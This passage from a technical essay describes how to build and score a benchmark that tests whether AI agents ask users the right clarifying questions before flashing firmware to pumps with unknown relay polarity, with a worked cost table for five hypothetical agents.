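Physical devices are the subject of Dai and colleagues' *Words to World*, but in their tasks the agent has its own cameras and sensors and doesn't depend on a user's reports. Testing physical queries would require a new benchmark, which a developer could build in five steps:

1. Build pairs of simulated devices that give the agent the same readings but need different actions.
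2. Add devices for which a file or log settles the question, and others for which the unknown fact doesn't matter.
3. Let the simulated user know what a person beside the device could see, hear or feel, and nothing else.
4. Put a price on each question, tell the agent what it is, and vary it between runs.
5. Decide in advance which answers will be wrong, missing or "can't tell", so that every agent faces the same ones.

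For the pump, each pair would consist of an active-high and an active-low relay board, with identical code, files and logs. Emulated hardware like EmbedGym's could run the agent's firmware to check whether the motor turns. A developer can also add pairs to an existing benchmark. Zhao and colleagues did this with a retail test by adding a second customer with the same name and postcode as the first. When a search returned the wrong customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. With a tool that required the user's street before returning an account, agents completed close to the same share of tasks as when there was only one customer.

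The pairs also let the developer check the test itself. If two devices look the same to an agent, it acts without asking equally often on both. If the rates differ by more than chance would explain, the developer has left a clue about which device is which, perhaps in a file name.

The devices in step 2 help identify agents that have learned to ask whether or not they need to. For some pumps, a parts list would name the board. Another device might be the pond pump, where the same program works on either board.

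The errors in step 5 should occur at the rates measured in real people, and some should persist when the agent repeats the question.

A test can vary the penalty for asking to see whether the agent takes it into account. In the pump example, knowing the polarity is worth at most 10 units, so an agent that asks as often when the penalty is 12 as when it is 2 isn't weighing the penalty against the value of the answer.

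### What to measure

No single number captures all of this. Five measures cover the main ways an agent can go wrong.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Action before asking | The share of runs in which the agent takes an action that depends on the unknown fact before it asks about it |
| Needless questions | The number of questions that a file or log could have answered, or whose answer couldn't change the best action |
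| Answers that changed the action | The share of answers that, if reversed, would lead the agent to act differently |
| Excess cost | The agent's total cost, including its questions, minus that of an agent that knows the hidden state |
| Recovery from a false report | The share of runs with a false report in which the agent still avoids the wrong action |

Writing firmware that works on both boards doesn't count as acting before asking, because the firmware doesn't depend on the polarity. The developer should report separately how often the agent acts before asking when a file identifies the device, since it is right to act without asking in those cases. Otherwise, an agent could improve its score by acting less often even when it should act. For example, in one of Zhao and colleagues' record tests, an instruction that cut wrong actions from 54% to 9% also made agents act less often when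 acting was right.

The developer can test whether an answer changed the agent's action by returning to the moment the answer arrived, replacing "running" with "not running", and letting the agent continue. Models vary from run to run, so each answer needs several trials.

Excess cost should also be compared with the lowest excess cost achievable with the information an agent can get, because no real agent can know the state for free. In the earlier pump example, an agent that can ask one question of a user who is right 80% of the time has an average cost of at least 8.2 units. If an agent averages 8.5, better decisions could lower its average by at most 0.3 units, even though an agent that knew the state would have a cost of zero.

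An agent could score perfectly on recovery from false reports by rejecting every report. The developer should therefore also state how often the agent rejects true reports and what problems this causes.

### Scoring five agents on twenty pumps

Suppose a small test contains 20 pumps, half with active-high boards and half with active-low ones. Nothing the agent can read identifies the board in ten of the pumps (five pairs), while a parts list identifies it in the other ten. As before, the penalty is 40 for the wrong firmware, 10 for firmware for both boards and 2 for a question. In this test, the penalty for a question applies even if nobody replies.

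The user's first answer is right for three of the five pairs and wrong for one, and the user never replies about the fifth. If the agent reverses the pin and asks the user to look again, the second answer is right. Every answer about the pumps on the parts list is right.

All five agents in the table read the parts list and follow it. The agents that ask the user build for both boards if they get no reply. The first column of results covers only the ten pumps that no file identifies.

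| Agent | Acted before asking | Needless questions | Answers that changed the action | Recovered from a false report | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses active-high | 10 of 10 | 0 | None received | None received | 200 |
| Builds for both boards | 0 of 10 | 0 | None received | None received | 100 |
| Asks about every pump, trusts the answer | 0 of 10 | 10 | 8 of 18 | 0 of 2 | 140 |
| Asks only if no file helps, trusts the answer | 0 of 10 | 0 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 120 |
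| Asks only if no file helps, checks the answer | 0 of 10 | 0 | 16 of 16 | 2 of 2 | 76 |

An agent that knew every board would have a total cost of zero, so the last column is also the excess cost. The fourth agent has a higher total than the agent that never asks and builds for both boards, although it looks almost ideal in the first three columns. It reads before it asks, wastes no questions and uses every answer. Its ten questions cost 20, two false reports cost 80 and two silences cost 20. A quarter of the answers it receives are wrong, and at that rate trusting them costs 10 units per pump on average, the same as building for both, so asking adds the cost of the questions and saves nothing.

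The fifth agent asks 18 questions instead of ten, at 2 units each, for a total of 36. It builds firmware for both boards when the two answers about a pump disagree or when nobody replies. This happens with four pumps and adds another 40 units. A third look at the two disputed pumps would add 4 units and, if it were right, save 20 units of extra firmware, bringing the total down from 76 to 60.

A real test needs far more than these 20 runs. Even with 80 runs per condition, as in Zhao and colleagues' tests, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5.6 percentage points. False reports from users are the hardest to measure, because only two of the 20 runs contain one. The developer can make them much more common in the test and then weight the runs to match how often real users are wrong. As long as the agent starts each run with no memory of earlier ones, it can't learn that the users in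 the test are unusually unreliable.
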